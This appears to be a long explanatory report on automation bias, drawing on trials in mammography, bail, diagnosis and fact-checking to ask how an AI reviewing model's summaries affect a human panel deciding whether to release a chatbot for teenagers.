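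The researchers could only calculate a range for the formula's performance on its own, because the formula never made the decisions in the trial. Their data were also interim and covered about 40% of the trial's cases, so they present the results as an illustration of the method rather than the trial's final findings. They judged whether each decision was correct by what the person would do if released on a signature bond. This ignores whether cash bail would have prevented the crime and how it would have harmed someone who could not pay.

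A company that withholds a chatbot never learns whether the chatbot would have harmed anyone, so it can't know the true error rate of review with or without AI-written summaries. It could still randomise which proposed launches are reviewed with a summary and compare the harm that follows in the two groups.

### More cancers found with fewer readings

The strongest evidence in favour of AI assistance comes from breast cancer screening in Sweden, where two radiologists normally read each mammogram. The MASAI trial randomised almost 106,000 women to this standard procedure or to one in which an AI system first gave the mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, by Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, describes the new procedure, in which one radiologist read mammograms with scores from 1 to 9 and two read those with a score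 of 10. The radiologists knew the risk score from the start. For scores of 8 and above, the system also marked suspicious areas, but the radiologists saw these marks only after first reading the images without them.

The team deliberately let the score influence radiologists, expecting them to look harder at high-scoring mammograms and raise fewer false alarms about low-scoring ones. For the 1% of mammograms with the highest risk, the team told radiologists to recall the woman for further tests unless the finding was an obvious false alarm.

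The table combines the full-trial results from *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) with the interval cancer count from Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*. Interval cancers are those diagnosed after a normal screening result and before the next scheduled screening, or within two years of the last one. They include the cancers that the screening missed.

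| | With AI | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women in the analysis | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Women recalled for tests | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |

Radiologists using AI found 29% more cancers with 44% fewer readings, and the false-alarm rate did not rise significantly. This is a large benefit even if the AI did not help with the cancers that screening misses.

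The evidence on those missed cancers is weaker. The count was 12% lower with AI support, but the 95% confidence interval in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) runs from 35% fewer to 18% more. The trial therefore met its main aim of ruling out an increase of more than 20%, but it did not prove the decrease that Lund University announced as "fewer missed cancer cases".

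Gommers and colleagues also report that sensitivity, the share of cancers that screening caught, rose from 73.8% to 80.5%. Most of this increase comes from the 76 additional cancers found at screening rather than the 11 fewer interval cancers. Doctors diagnosed 420 cancers in the AI group and 355 in the other, although randomisation should have made the true numbers similar. Apart from chance, the extra 65 must be cancers that would have surfaced later or never caused trouble. Early detection may save lives in the first case but leads to unnecessary treatment in the second. The trial did not measure deaths or overdiagnosis, so its results don't show how many were of each kind.

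MASAI also had no group in which the AI decided alone, so although it shows that the new procedure is better than the old one in important respects, it doesn't show that radiologists with AI outperform AI by itself. An earlier analysis of about 80,000 women suggests that the AI's sorting was very good. In the AI group, the 7% of women with a score of 10 accounted for 208 of the 244 cancers found. Radiologists found only six cancers among the 30,464 women with scores from 1 to 7.

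Lång and colleagues saw no sign of harmful automation bias, because false alarms had not increased. That is good evidence against one kind of commission error, recalling women just because the AI flagged them. It is little evidence about omission errors, which would appear as interval cancers in women with low risk scores. The final results make a large increase in those cancers unlikely. But Lång and colleagues warned that radiologists might come to rely on the AI too much once studies had found it safe.

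Part of the success surely comes from the design. A radiologist still looked at every woman's mammogram, and the saving came mainly from dropping the second look at cases with low scores. When a release panel reads a two-page summary instead of the logs, nobody on the panel examines the original evidence. A closer equivalent to the screening design would be one reviewer for each set of logs and two for the riskiest sets.

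### When a score changes how people weigh risk

A reviewing model can change more than accuracy. A bail decision depends on how likely a person is to commit a crime and how much that risk should count against the person's liberty. A risk score should improve the estimate of the risk without changing how much weight it gets. Green and Chen (2021) tested this in *Algorithmic Risk Assessments Can Alter Human Decision-Making Processes in High-Stakes Government Contexts*.

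Green and Chen recruited 2,140 people online to judge either defendants awaiting trial or applicants for government home-improvement loans. Some participants saw a risk score and others didn't. In each group, some estimated the risk and others made the decision. Green and Chen kept these tasks separate because estimating a risk could make people pay more attention to it when deciding. They used the average estimate for each defendant or applicant as a stand-in for the risk that the deciding participants perceived.

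They then modelled the probability *P* of a negative decision, meaning detention or a refused loan:

log(*P* / (1 − *P*)) = *a* + *b* × risk + *c* × shown + *d* × risk × shown

"Risk" is the perceived risk, and "shown" is 1 if participants saw the score and 0 if they didn't. The full model also allows for differences between participants and between cases. If the score only improves people's estimates, *c* and *d* are zero, because people who perceive the same risk decide the same way with or without it. A positive *c* means the score makes people more cautious at every level of perceived risk, and a positive *d* means it makes them respond more strongly to increases in perceived risk.

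The score gave only a percentage and never recommended a decision. It improved participants' estimates of risk, but it also changed how they used those estimates. In the loan cases they became more cautious at every level of risk, which reduced government aid by 8.3%. In the bail cases they reacted more strongly to higher risk, which increased the racial disparity in detention by 1.9%. Green and Chen obtained these figures by simulating what would have happened if the score had improved the estimates and changed nothing else.

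The participants were lay people making hypothetical decisions, and professionals may have firmer views on how much risk to accept. The result still matters for release panels because a risk summary lists what could go wrong. A summary with two pages on secrecy and dieting, and nothing on the students who came to understand fractions, could make a panel more cautious than the company's policy intends. More caution might well be right for a children's product, but the company should choose it openly. A test that only counts correct predictions would not reveal the change.

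### How much carries over to a release panel

The judge and the radiologists decided many similar cases, and researchers could eventually learn the outcomes of many of them. Release decisions differ in ways that make the effect of AI assistance harder to measure and may also change that effect.

Serious harms are rare, so a trial of AI assistance would have to be very large. Suppose one launch in 100 contains a serious problem, and AI assistance reduces the share of these problems that reviewers miss from 30% to 20%. A trial would need about 290 problematic launches with assistance and 290 without, or 58,000 launches in total, to have an 80% chance of detecting this improvement. At 20,000 reviews a year, Meta would need almost three years. A developer that releases a dozen models a year could not run such a trial on its own decisions and would have to use test cases with known problems.

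Reviewers of deployment decisions get feedback late, if at all. The MASAI trial followed women for two years and could count the cancers that appeared. But if a chatbot teaches a girl to hide skipped meals, her parents may never connect her illness with the chatbot, and the panel that approved it may never hear of her. Reviewers therefore have little chance to learn when the reviewing model is wrong. This is a serious disadvantage if Vaccaro and colleagues are right that whether people and AI do better together than either does alone depends on people knowing when to trust the AI.

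Release panels are also committees, whereas the judge decided alone and one radiologist read most of the mammograms in the AI group. When a committee votes, its overall accuracy can hide the damage done by shared advice. If five reviewers with the accuracies from the invented company vote independently, the majority is right in about 90% of cases without the model. If all five see the model's recommendation, the majority is right in about 91%, which is better than the model alone. But in the cases where the model is wrong, the majority is right only 32% of the time, compared with 90% without its help if those cases are no harder than the others. Real panel members talk to one another, so the exact figures would differ, but a five-person panel offers much less protection against a wrong summary when everyone reads that summary than when they read different parts of the logs.

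Finally, a release panel may be under *commercial pressure*, the incentive to launch that Krieger described at Meta. A radiologist gains nothing from clearing a woman who has cancer, but a panel under this pressure may question the reviewing model's flags and accept its reassurances. The model would then prevent fewer harmful launches than it would with disinterested reviewers. Experiments on people with no stake in the answer cannot measure the size of this effect.

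## Why do reviewers accept wrong advice and overlook what was not flagged?

The invented company's reviewers corrected only 48 of their model's 120 mistakes. To find out whether real professionals do better, researchers give them advice with planted errors and measure how much their performance drops.

Sánchez describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms, each with a suggestion they believed came from a new AI product. They rated each image on BI-RADS, the standard scale for breast imaging. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the product credibility, but 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. Experience helped, but even the very experienced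 radiologists misrated more than half of the mammograms that came with a wrong suggestion.

A release panel reads arguments as well as ratings, so a trial with written advice is a closer parallel. *Trust or Verify?* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2025) sets out the protocol for one with doctors in Pakistan. All 44 participants had taken a 20-hour course on language models, which included how to evaluate their output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. Half the doctors got the recommendations unchanged. For the other half, the researchers altered three of the six recommendations to include errors that trained doctors should be able to identify.

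In the preprint *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, graders who didn't know which group a doctor belonged to gave an average score of 84.9% to doctors who received the unchanged advice and 73.3% to those who received the faulty advice. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The doctors' preferred diagnosis was correct in 90.5% of cases with the unchanged advice and 76.1% with the faulty advice.

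These averages understate the harm in the cases with errors because they include three cases without errors. If the errors did not affect those three, the unadjusted gap in the faulty cases was about 23 points. NEJM Clinician reports that only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, so the gap was probably larger among doctors who read the faulty advice.

The trial had no group without AI, so it can't show whether faulty advice was worse than no advice. Everyone took the course, so the trial also can't show how much the course helped. The advice was wrong in half of all cases, much more often than most doctors would see in practice. Still, the doctors made errors by following the model even though they knew about the danger and could ignore it.

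Similar errors happen outside experiments. *Black Box Warning*, an article on language models in infectious-disease medicine, cites a study of electrocardiograms that a computer had misread as atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm. Clinicians accepted the wrong reading in a quarter of cases, and 10% led to unnecessary drug treatment.

### Bias that no single case reveals

Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre studied discrimination in AI recommendations, a kind of error that is harder to see. They asked 1,411 human-resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany to make hiring or lending decisions. Some got recommendations from an AI designed to be fair, and others from a generic AI that discriminated. The professionals were equally likely to follow either AI, and their oversight did not prevent the discrimination. The fair AI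 reduced gender bias in the decisions but not nationality bias.

These results don't support a claim of blind deference. In a conference abstract, Gaudeul and colleagues report that participants followed the advice in 55% of cases. If each decision had two options, people who ignored the AI completely would still agree with it about half the time. EU Policy Lab (2024), an earlier account from the Commission, says that the overseers "largely ignored AI advice". EU Policy Lab (2025) instead emphasises that they were just as likely to follow the unfair system as the fair one.

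Both descriptions can be true, because the professionals gave the machine only limited weight but gave the same weight to good and bad advice. One reason may be that discrimination seldom shows in a single case. A bank employee who sees the AI turn down one foreign applicant cannot tell whether it would have accepted a German with the same income. A release panel that discusses a reviewing model's flags one at a time has the same difficulty. It could approve every decision without noticing that the model is stricter about some groups of users than others.

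### What a check costs

The simplest explanation for why reviewers accept wrong advice is that checking takes effort and usually finds nothing. Suppose the panel's risk summary contains 40 factual claims, and checking each one against the logs takes 15 minutes, or ten hours in total. If 5% of the claims are wrong, the panel finds two errors, spending five hours on each. If the company then improves the model until only 1% are wrong, the panel spends an average of 25 hours per error, though the remaining errors may be just as dangerous.

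*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) develops this idea into a theory that treats over-reliance as a strategic choice, though often an unconscious one. A person can accept the AI's answer with almost no effort, verify it, or do the task alone. People choose whichever option seems to offer the best return for the effort. The theory therefore predicts that they will rely on the AI less when a correct answer is worth more to them or when checking becomes easier.

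The theory also offers a reason why most experiments, contrary to designers' expectations, found that people caught no more of an AI's errors when it explained its answers. According to Vasconcelos and colleagues, the explanations in those experiments took about as much effort to check as the task itself. For example, one AI estimated the calories in a photographed meal and explained its estimate by listing the calories in each ingredient. To check the list, a person had to estimate the calories themselves.

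They tested the theory with mazes that had four possible exits. A simulated AI picked an exit and was right 80% of the time. Some participants also saw the AI's route highlighted on the maze, and whenever the AI was wrong, the route went through a wall. These participants could therefore check an answer by following the route instead of solving the maze.

In the first experiment, with 340 participants, people who saw only the AI's answer accepted more wrong answers in medium mazes than in easy ones. The highlighted route made no difference in easy mazes, as predicted. It reduced over-reliance in the hardest mazes (50 by 50 squares). Vasconcelos and colleagues had also expected a reduction in medium mazes but didn't find one, so an explanation may have to save a lot of effort to change people's behaviour.

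In later experiments that varied effort and reward directly, over-reliance fell further when the explanation was easier to follow, and fell when participants could earn more for correct answers. This is good evidence that people don't defer to machines automatically. But each maze had one correct exit, and anyone who checked the simulated explanations could always see the AI's mistakes, whereas a language model's explanation can contain the same mistake as its verdict.

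The theory predicts that the release panel will tend to verify claims that come with evidence and accept claims that something is absent. A link from "age check effective in all runs" to the log lines might cut the time needed to check that claim from 15 minutes to three, which would make the panel more likely to check it. But no link can make the claim "no conversation encouraged dieting" quick to check, because that requires reading all 4,000 pages.

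Time pressure makes checking harder. Romeo and Conti (2025), in *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration*, cite earlier reviews that link automation bias to time pressure and to the difficulty of verifying the machine's output. Those reviews give most weight to mental overload, which can occur even when a person has only one task. Relieving a reviewer of other work for the day would therefore not be enough if there is too much evidence to take in. The doctors in Pakistan had an average of 12.5 minutes per case, but the trial did not vary the time limit, so we don't know how many of their errors more time would have prevented.

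### Preferring not to know

The theory suggests that people would check more if checking took almost no effort. But in *Preference for Explainable AI*, Chan (2026) found a situation in which many people did not want to check even then. Chan recruited 2,512 people online, according to Rand (2026) in *Employees Aren't Questioning AI Advice Enough*. They acted as loan officers for a private US lender and decided on real loans of $10,000. They saw pairs of unemployed applicants, and an AI rated one applicant's default risk at under 10% and the other's at over 90%.

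*Explanations on Mute*, from the Harvard Business School AI Institute, describes an experiment in which participants could choose whether to see an AI's prediction and, in many versions, an explanation of how the AI reached it. Roughly 80% looked at the prediction, but only about 45% chose to see the explanation.

This gap widened when participants' bonuses depended on the outcome. Some participants received a fixed bonus of $0.50, while others received $1.00 if the borrower repaid the loan. Altiorem's *Preference for explainable AI*, a summary of the research, reports that the second group was 8.8 percentage points more likely to avoid the explanation, even though they had more reason to want an accurate prediction.

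Participants who skipped the AI's explanations were avoiding the possibility of learning that it had penalised a borrower for being a woman or not being white, not simply saving effort. When Chan replaced the applicants' demographic details with arbitrary ones, the difference between the two groups almost vanished. When explanations did reveal such a penalty, participants were 7.4 percentage points more likely to move towards dividing the money equally. Chan describes the avoidance as "consistent with willful ignorance", because someone who had not seen the explanation could follow the profitable recommendation with an easier conscience.

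The participants may have been right to expect more repayments if they followed the AI, so this isn't automation bias in the usual sense. But, like automation bias, it leads people to accept a machine's output without examining it. A product manager whose bonus depends on Friday's launch has a similar reason to accept "approve, with monitoring" without asking what the monitoring is for. People may behave differently when a child could get hurt, but a launch bonus is also usually much larger than the experiment's one-dollar incentive.

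Participants who could punish the loan officers did not treat ignorance as an excuse. They imposed penalties of 13.3% of earnings on officers who had a repayment bonus and accepted biased recommendations. Altiorem reports that the penalties were 51.0% higher for officers who had chosen not to find out whether race and gender played a part.

Chan's second experiment removed the moral conflict and found that people also skip explanations because they fail to see how useful they are. Participants considered a loan that the AI had labelled "high risk", possibly because the applicant had a two-year gap in employment. They said how much they would pay to learn whether the gap was the reason. Then they were told that the applicant had spent those two years earning a professional certificate. This made the explanation more valuable, because if the gap was the reason for the label, the label was probably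 wrong. But the amount participants would pay fell by 25.6%. It rose, by 23.7%, only when someone guided them through the logic.

The child-safety specialist on the panel could easily make this mistake. Because she knows teenagers well, the model's reasons may seem unnecessary to her, although she is the person best able to tell whether they make sense.

### Confident prose and shared responsibility

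Language models may encourage over-reliance because their output is well written, whereas a wrong output from an older system was often just a wrong number. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, argue that people mistake polished style for reliable content. The text has the same assured tone whether its facts are true or invented, and its citations and tidy structure make it sound like an expert's work.

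This is plausible, but the evidence is thin. Sánchez also finds it plausible but notes that none of the studies in his review of clinical reasoning tested it directly. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* describes research in which laypeople and physicians deferred more to an AI recommendation if they saw it before forming their own view. Deference was particularly strong when a language model's explanation came first. But this shows the effect of order at least as much as the effect of the writing. A direct test would give reviewers the same wrong claim in confident prose and in clumsy notes, and compare how many accept it.

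Another possible cause is shared responsibility. *Automation Bias and Errors* (Skitka et al., 2000) compared two-person crews with individuals in a simulated cockpit. The crews were just as likely as individuals to miss events that the automation failed to report and to follow its wrong directives.

The experiment does not prove that each crew member left the checking to the other, since both may have trusted the same display. *Accountability and Automation Bias* (Skitka and colleagues, 2000) gives more direct evidence that responsibility matters. In this related experiment, people made fewer errors when they had to answer for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions. A company that wants this benefit should probably ask each of the five panel members to answer for particular claims in the summary. If all five sign for the whole document instead, each can easily assume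 that another member opened the appendix.

### Cases without a flag

Skitka and colleagues also found that omission and commission errors had different causes. People missed unreported events because their vigilance lapsed. They followed wrong directives because they disregarded other information and believed the machine's judgment was superior. A reviewer who distrusts every flag may therefore still overlook an unflagged case.

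Neglecting such cases can even be reasonable. In the earlier example, a screening tool divided 10,000 cases into a flagged and an unflagged pile. The table shows how long a reviewer who recognises every problem would need to find one in each pile, at ten minutes per case.

| | Flagged cases | Unflagged cases |
|---|---|---|
| Cases | 585 | 9,415 |
| Serious problems | 90 | 10 |
| Cases read per problem found | 6.5 | about 940 |
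| Time per problem found | 65 minutes | about 157 hours |

A reviewer with a deadline wouldn't spend 157 hours on the second pile. But that figure holds only if the tool misses problems evenly. If it misses every problem in Spanish, one in 100 unflagged Spanish conversations contains a serious problem, and a reviewer who reads only those conversations would find one in about 17 hours. If the panel doesn't know where the tool is weak, it can't make this calculation, and the absence of a flag looks equally reassuring in every language.

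People are also worse at finding things that are rare. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, asked people to look for tools in cluttered pictures. People missed 7% of the tools when half of the pictures contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. People who seldom find anything get used to answering "no" and stop looking sooner.

An accurate flag makes this worse for the unflagged cases. Problems occur in one in 100 of all cases but only about one in 940 of the unflagged ones, so a reviewer who searches those will almost never find one. The size of the effect may differ for chatbot logs, since reading them is different from searching pictures. But a reviewer who has read 500 harmless conversations about algebra is unlikely to be very suspicious of the next one.

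### Too many false alarms

Reviewers also handle flagged cases worse if most of the flags are wrong. The standard example is hospital software that warns doctors about drug interactions and allergies. *Overriding of drug safety alerts in computerized physician order entry* (van der Sijs et al., 2006), a review of the research, found that doctors overrode 49% to 96% of the alerts.

Many of these overrides were surely right. A doctor who already knows about an interaction and is monitoring it doesn't need an alert. The override rate alone therefore doesn't show how many useful warnings doctors ignored. But overriding can become a habit, and the habit can seem to work. In the example above, 15% of the flags are right, so a reviewer who dismisses all of them unread will be right 85% of the time. If problems are ten times rarer, the same reviewer will be right more than 98% of the time. A company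 that measured only the accuracy of these decisions would rate this reviewer highly, even though the reviewer missed every real problem that was flagged.

Doctors who override most alerts can still follow a wrong one. *Black Box Warning* cites a study of electronic prescribing in which erroneous alerts increased the overall number of prescribing errors. Expertise doesn't reliably produce the right amount of trust either, and the same expert may well dismiss a correct flag and accept a false reassurance. Medical Economics reports that roughly 75% of the studies on algorithm aversion found that people distrust and override algorithmic advice even after learning that it is more accurate than they are, and that highly trained experts do so most. Yet in Dratsch's experiment, very experienced radiologists still accepted many wrong suggestions.

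### Screeners who noticed the wrong scores

The strongest counter-evidence comes from real decisions at a child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) studied in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*. Staff there decide which reports of possible abuse or neglect to investigate, and software shows them a score for the child's risk. A technical fault made the software show wrong scores for some children, which gave the researchers a natural version of the planted-error experiments.

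The screeners did use the tool, and their decisions changed after the county introduced it. But they were less likely to follow its recommendation when the score was wrong, even when they needed a supervisor's approval to override it. They had no warning of the fault, so they evidently noticed for themselves that some scores did not fit the case.

The most likely reason is that the screeners had other evidence. A screener has spoken to the caller and can look at the family's records, so a score that is far too low will conflict with what she already knows. The professionals in the Commission's study had no comparable way to recognise a discriminatory recommendation. The release panel is in a position more like that of the professionals than that of the screeners, because nearly everything it knows about the logs comes from the reviewing model's summary.

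Experience with a bad tool may not teach reviewers to disregard its advice. An article in The Parliament Magazine describes an experiment in which people did not learn to disregard poor algorithmic recommendations, even after using the algorithm and receiving an explanation of how it worked.

Romeo and Conti's review of 35 studies, with 19,774 participants, also found that the strength of automation bias depends on factors such as people's professional expertise, their knowledge of AI and how hard the output is to verify. Explanations often made a system more acceptable to users without making their decisions more accurate. Technical explanations could add to misplaced trust, and so could very simple ones, especially among less experienced professionals. Romeo and Conti see the most promise in getting users to verify the output themselves, which fits the results of the maze experiments.

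The review included only studies that focused on automation bias or over-reliance, so it can't show how common the problem is in ordinary work. It does suggest that the problem depends partly on what a company shows its reviewers. A second trial with doctors, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, also suggests this. Seventy-two doctors received recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, again with errors in three of six cases. Those who also saw cues about the advice's likely accuracy scored 7.6 percentage points higher.

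### Losing the skill to check

All of these experiments tested people who could already do the job without AI. A reviewer who works with AI for years may lose some of that ability and so catch fewer errors, even when checking conscientiously. Ibrahim and colleagues distinguish this long-term dependence from over-reliance on a particular wrong answer, though each can reinforce the other. They accept that losing some skill at mental arithmetic matters little, because calculators are highly reliable and arithmetic is a narrow skill. But language models are less reliable, and people need the skills at risk, such as critical reasoning, to notice the models' errors.

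The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, where AI helped doctors find more precancerous growths while they were using it. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń and colleagues (2025) examined how the same doctors performed without it. Four centres in Poland introduced an AI that marks suspicious spots, but doctors still did some examinations without it. The researchers compared unaided examinations from the three months before the AI was introduced with those from the three months after.

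The share of patients found to have such a growth fell from 28.4% of 795 to 22.4% of 648. This drop of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5) is unlikely to be due to chance. The doctors were experienced, which makes such a rapid decline more surprising.

But the study was observational, and critics have offered other explanations. Total colonoscopies at the centres, with and without AI, rose from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second, so the doctors may have been more tired or hurried. The patients may also have differed between the periods in ways the researchers could not fully adjust for. And the study had no comparison group of centres that never introduced AI, which would have shown whether detection fell there too.

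Even if AI caused the decline, the doctors may not have lost skill. They may have got used to waiting for the machine to mark a spot and looked less carefully when it was off. This habit would be easier to reverse than a loss of skill, but patients examined without the AI would be no better off. Medical Economics calls deskilling "a pattern already documented" among endoscopists, which is too strong a claim to base on one study of this kind.

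A release panel could lose different skills. A reviewer who reads raw logs for half a day learns how teenagers phrase things, which harmless topics lead to harmful ones, and what a chatbot sounds like shortly before it goes wrong. Someone who has read only summaries for two years may no longer recognise these signs when she opens a log to check a flag, and new members may never have learned them. The Polish centres could detect a change because they knew their detection rate from before they introduced the AI. A company that gives its reviewers a reviewing model without first measuring how well they do unaided will have no baseline for detecting such a change.

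## What should reviewers be shown, and when?

A company could protect its reviewers' skills by taking the reviewing model away, but they would then be unable to get through 4,000 pages by Friday. It is more practical to choose which parts of the model's work to show reviewers, and whether to show them before or after reviewers have formed their own view. In one of the most detailed comparisons, Google DeepMind tested nine ways of showing people the same AI's work.

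### Google DeepMind's fact-checkers

In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) asked online workers with no particular skill at fact-checking to judge whether sentences written by Google's Gemini chatbot were accurate. The 1,918 sentences came from answers to real users. Three trained raters had checked each one, and their majority view counted as the truth.

The team also built an AI fact-checker. It split each sentence into separate claims, searched the web, picked out word-for-word quotes, reasoned about each claim and gave a verdict. The researchers ran it 50 times per sentence, discarded badly formatted runs and took the most common verdict. The AI's confidence was the share of remaining runs that gave this verdict. If 30 of 40 runs gave the verdict "accurate", its confidence was 75%. The measure was fairly reliable, in that the AI was right more often when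 its confidence was higher.

The AI alone judged 87.7% of the sentences correctly, and individual people 75.1%. A majority vote among several people raised human accuracy to 80.6%, still below the AI. But on the 280 sentences where the AI's confidence was 62% or lower, the AI was right only 60.5% of the time and the human majority 71.3%. Using the human verdict for these 280 sentences and the AI's verdict for the other 1,638 raised overall accuracy to 89.3%. This complementarity came purely from dividing the work, since the people had not yet seen anything the AI produced.

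In a later round, the people judging the 280 sentences also saw the AI's search results and selected quotes, but not its verdict. Overall accuracy then reached 91.3%.

### Nine ways to show the same analysis

To find out what kind of help works best, Jain and colleagues divided raters into ten groups of about 72 each. One group worked without help, eight saw different selections from the AI's output, and the last saw a "debate", meaning two complete analyses that argued for opposite verdicts. The table compares how each aided group did on the 280 hard sentences with how the unaided group did. "No clear change" means the difference was not statistically significant.

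| What raters saw | Accuracy when the AI's verdict was right | Accuracy when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing from the AI | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results only | No clear change | No clear change |
| Search results and selected quotes | 79.3% (better) | 64.0% (no clear change) |
| Verdict only | Better | No clear change |
| Two other versions without a verdict | Better | No clear change |
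| Verdict and confidence | Better | Worse |
| Quotes, reasoning and verdict | 86% (better) | Worse |
| Quotes, reasoning, verdict and confidence | 84% (better) | Worse |
| Two opposing analyses | No clear change | No clear change |

Three forms caused over-reliance, and all three showed the verdict with either a confidence score or the AI's reasoning to support it. The group that saw quotes, reasoning and verdict was right 69.8% of the time overall, which implies an accuracy of about 45% when the AI was wrong, some 16 points worse than people with no help. Gains on the sentences the AI got right roughly cancelled this out, so a company that measured only average accuracy would conclude that the full analysis made little difference.

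The search results and quotes were the only form of assistance that significantly raised average accuracy, from 67.3% to 73.3%. A likely reason is that the AI can find relevant evidence even when it reaches the wrong conclusion. A rater can draw the right conclusion from a relevant quote, but if the AI's argument is also shown, the rater has to notice the mistake and reject it.

This result is less certain than it looks, because the researchers compared nine forms of help with the same control group. If none had any effect and the comparisons were independent, there would still be about a 19% chance of at least one having a p-value of 0.023 or lower, as this one did.

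Warnings did not prevent over-reliance. Every assisted rater had learned in the tutorial that the AI could make mistakes, and each analysis carried a notice that it might be misleading. Jain and colleagues also repeated three of the conditions with a bonus that doubled the hourly pay of raters who got at least 80% right, but people who saw the reasoning and verdict over-relied on them as before. Higher rewards did reduce over-reliance in the maze experiments, but a wrong route is easy to see, whereas a rater who tries harder to check a persuasive argument may still be persuaded by it.

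### Why the benefit faded

Jain and colleagues later ran a third round with the same pool of raters, who by then had practised on this task and similar ones. Unassisted individuals judged 82.7% of all the sentences correctly, up from 75.1% in the first round. On the 280 hard sentences, they scored 74.1% without help, slightly more than the less practised raters had scored with the quotes.

The quotes no longer made a significant difference, and the full analysis with verdict and confidence now lowered accuracy on the hard sentences from 74.1% to 70.0%. Practised raters had probably learned to find good evidence on the web themselves, so the quotes gave them little new information, but the AI's wrong verdicts could still mislead them.

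The third round also casts doubt on the 91.3%. Everyone who had taken part before could join the round that produced this figure, and Jain and colleagues acknowledge that practice may have contributed to it. When they compared equally practised raters, dividing the work gave 90.3% without the quotes and 90.5% with them. They also chose the 62% cut-off using the same sentences they used to measure the gain, so the gain would probably be somewhat smaller on new sentences. Still, dividing the work beat the AI alone in every round, so that finding is more secure than the extra benefit of the quotes.

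A release panel might benefit from quotes for longer than these raters did. With practice, anyone can find a fact about algae on the web in a minute or two, but nobody can learn to find one sentence about skipped meals in 4,000 pages that quickly. The harm from verdicts is more likely to carry over to a panel, because an experienced child-safety specialist who follows a wrong verdict sets aside better judgment than a rater would.

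### What written reasons do

Reviewing models usually give reasons for their verdicts, and many designers assume that these reasons help a reviewer notice bad advice. Lane, Boussioux and colleagues (2025), in *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations*, tested this with 48 entries to a global health challenge at MIT Solve, a programme that funds ventures with a social purpose. The 228 evaluators (72 experts and 156 volunteers from the wider community) made a total of 3,002 decisions about whether an entry was good enough to go on to the next stage.

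Evaluators made some decisions alone. For others, they saw a pass-or-fail recommendation from GPT-4, with or without a written rationale. Evaluators who saw AI advice were 19% more likely to agree with the AI's recommendation, especially when it was to reject. Both kinds of advice led to better screening than evaluators achieved alone, but the rationales increased compliance without further improving quality.

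Lane and colleagues found that evaluators were more likely to follow a rationale that was persuasive and consistent across the judging criteria. They suggest that people use coherence as a shortcut for judging advice. This shortcut works poorly with a language model, which can write a coherent rationale for a wrong verdict as easily as for a right one.

The kind of criterion mattered too. In *The Narrative AI Advantage*, an earlier version of the study with somewhat different estimates, Lane, Boussioux and colleagues reported that evaluators with AI advice were 9 percentage points more likely to fail an entry. When the AI objected on objective grounds, adding a rationale made no significant difference. When it objected on subjective grounds, evaluators followed it 12 percentage points more often if it gave a rationale. Experts were affected as much as everyone else. An evaluator can check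 whether an entry meets a factual requirement, but has nothing to check "not innovative enough" against except the AI's argument. An ethical flag such as "encourages secrecy" is closer to a subjective objection, so written reasons are likely to influence a release panel most on the questions that are hardest to verify.

Rejections may be especially persuasive because one fault is enough to justify failing an entry, whereas justifying a pass means arguing that nothing important is wrong. This is a guess that the experiment did not test.

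Lane and colleagues report what they call concerning evidence that the rationales may lead people to reject more unconventional ideas with high potential. The effect on wrong approvals is less well documented. APH Networks' *When AI explains its decision, humans may stop thinking independently* relays a Computerworld report that evaluators also accepted the AI's approval of ideas that experts considered poor, and deferred more to incorrect decisions when the AI explained them. The article gives no figures for either type of error.

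### When a wrong "safe" costs more than a wrong "unsafe"

In a competition, a wrong rejection loses a good idea, while a wrong approval wastes some of the next judge's time. In a release review, a wrong approval does more damage than a wrong rejection. Wrongly withholding the chatbot for teenagers delays the company by some weeks and leaves students with less help with fractions, but wrongly releasing it may hurt children. A push towards rejection could therefore help a release panel even if it harms a competition.

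Whether it is useful depends on how many extra false alarms it produces. Suppose that 50 out of 1,000 proposed launches have a serious problem and that the company considers wrongly calling a launch safe 20 times as bad as wrongly calling one unsafe. The figures in the table are invented.

| What the model explains | Wrong "safe" | Wrong "unsafe" | Total cost at 20 to 1 | Total cost at 10 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
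| Nothing | 10 | 40 | 240 | 140 |
| Only its "unsafe" verdicts | 7 | 90 | 230 | 160 |
| All its verdicts | 12 | 90 | 330 | 210 |

Explaining the "unsafe" verdicts leads to three fewer harmful launches but 50 more needless delays than explaining nothing, so the two options break even if a harmful launch is about 17 times as bad as a needless delay. Explaining is slightly better if the ratio is 20 to 1 and worse if it is 10 to 1. The company therefore has to decide on this ratio before it can tell whether an explanation helps. Few companies are likely to have written the ratio down, but they choose one implicitly whenever they set a cut-off for flags.

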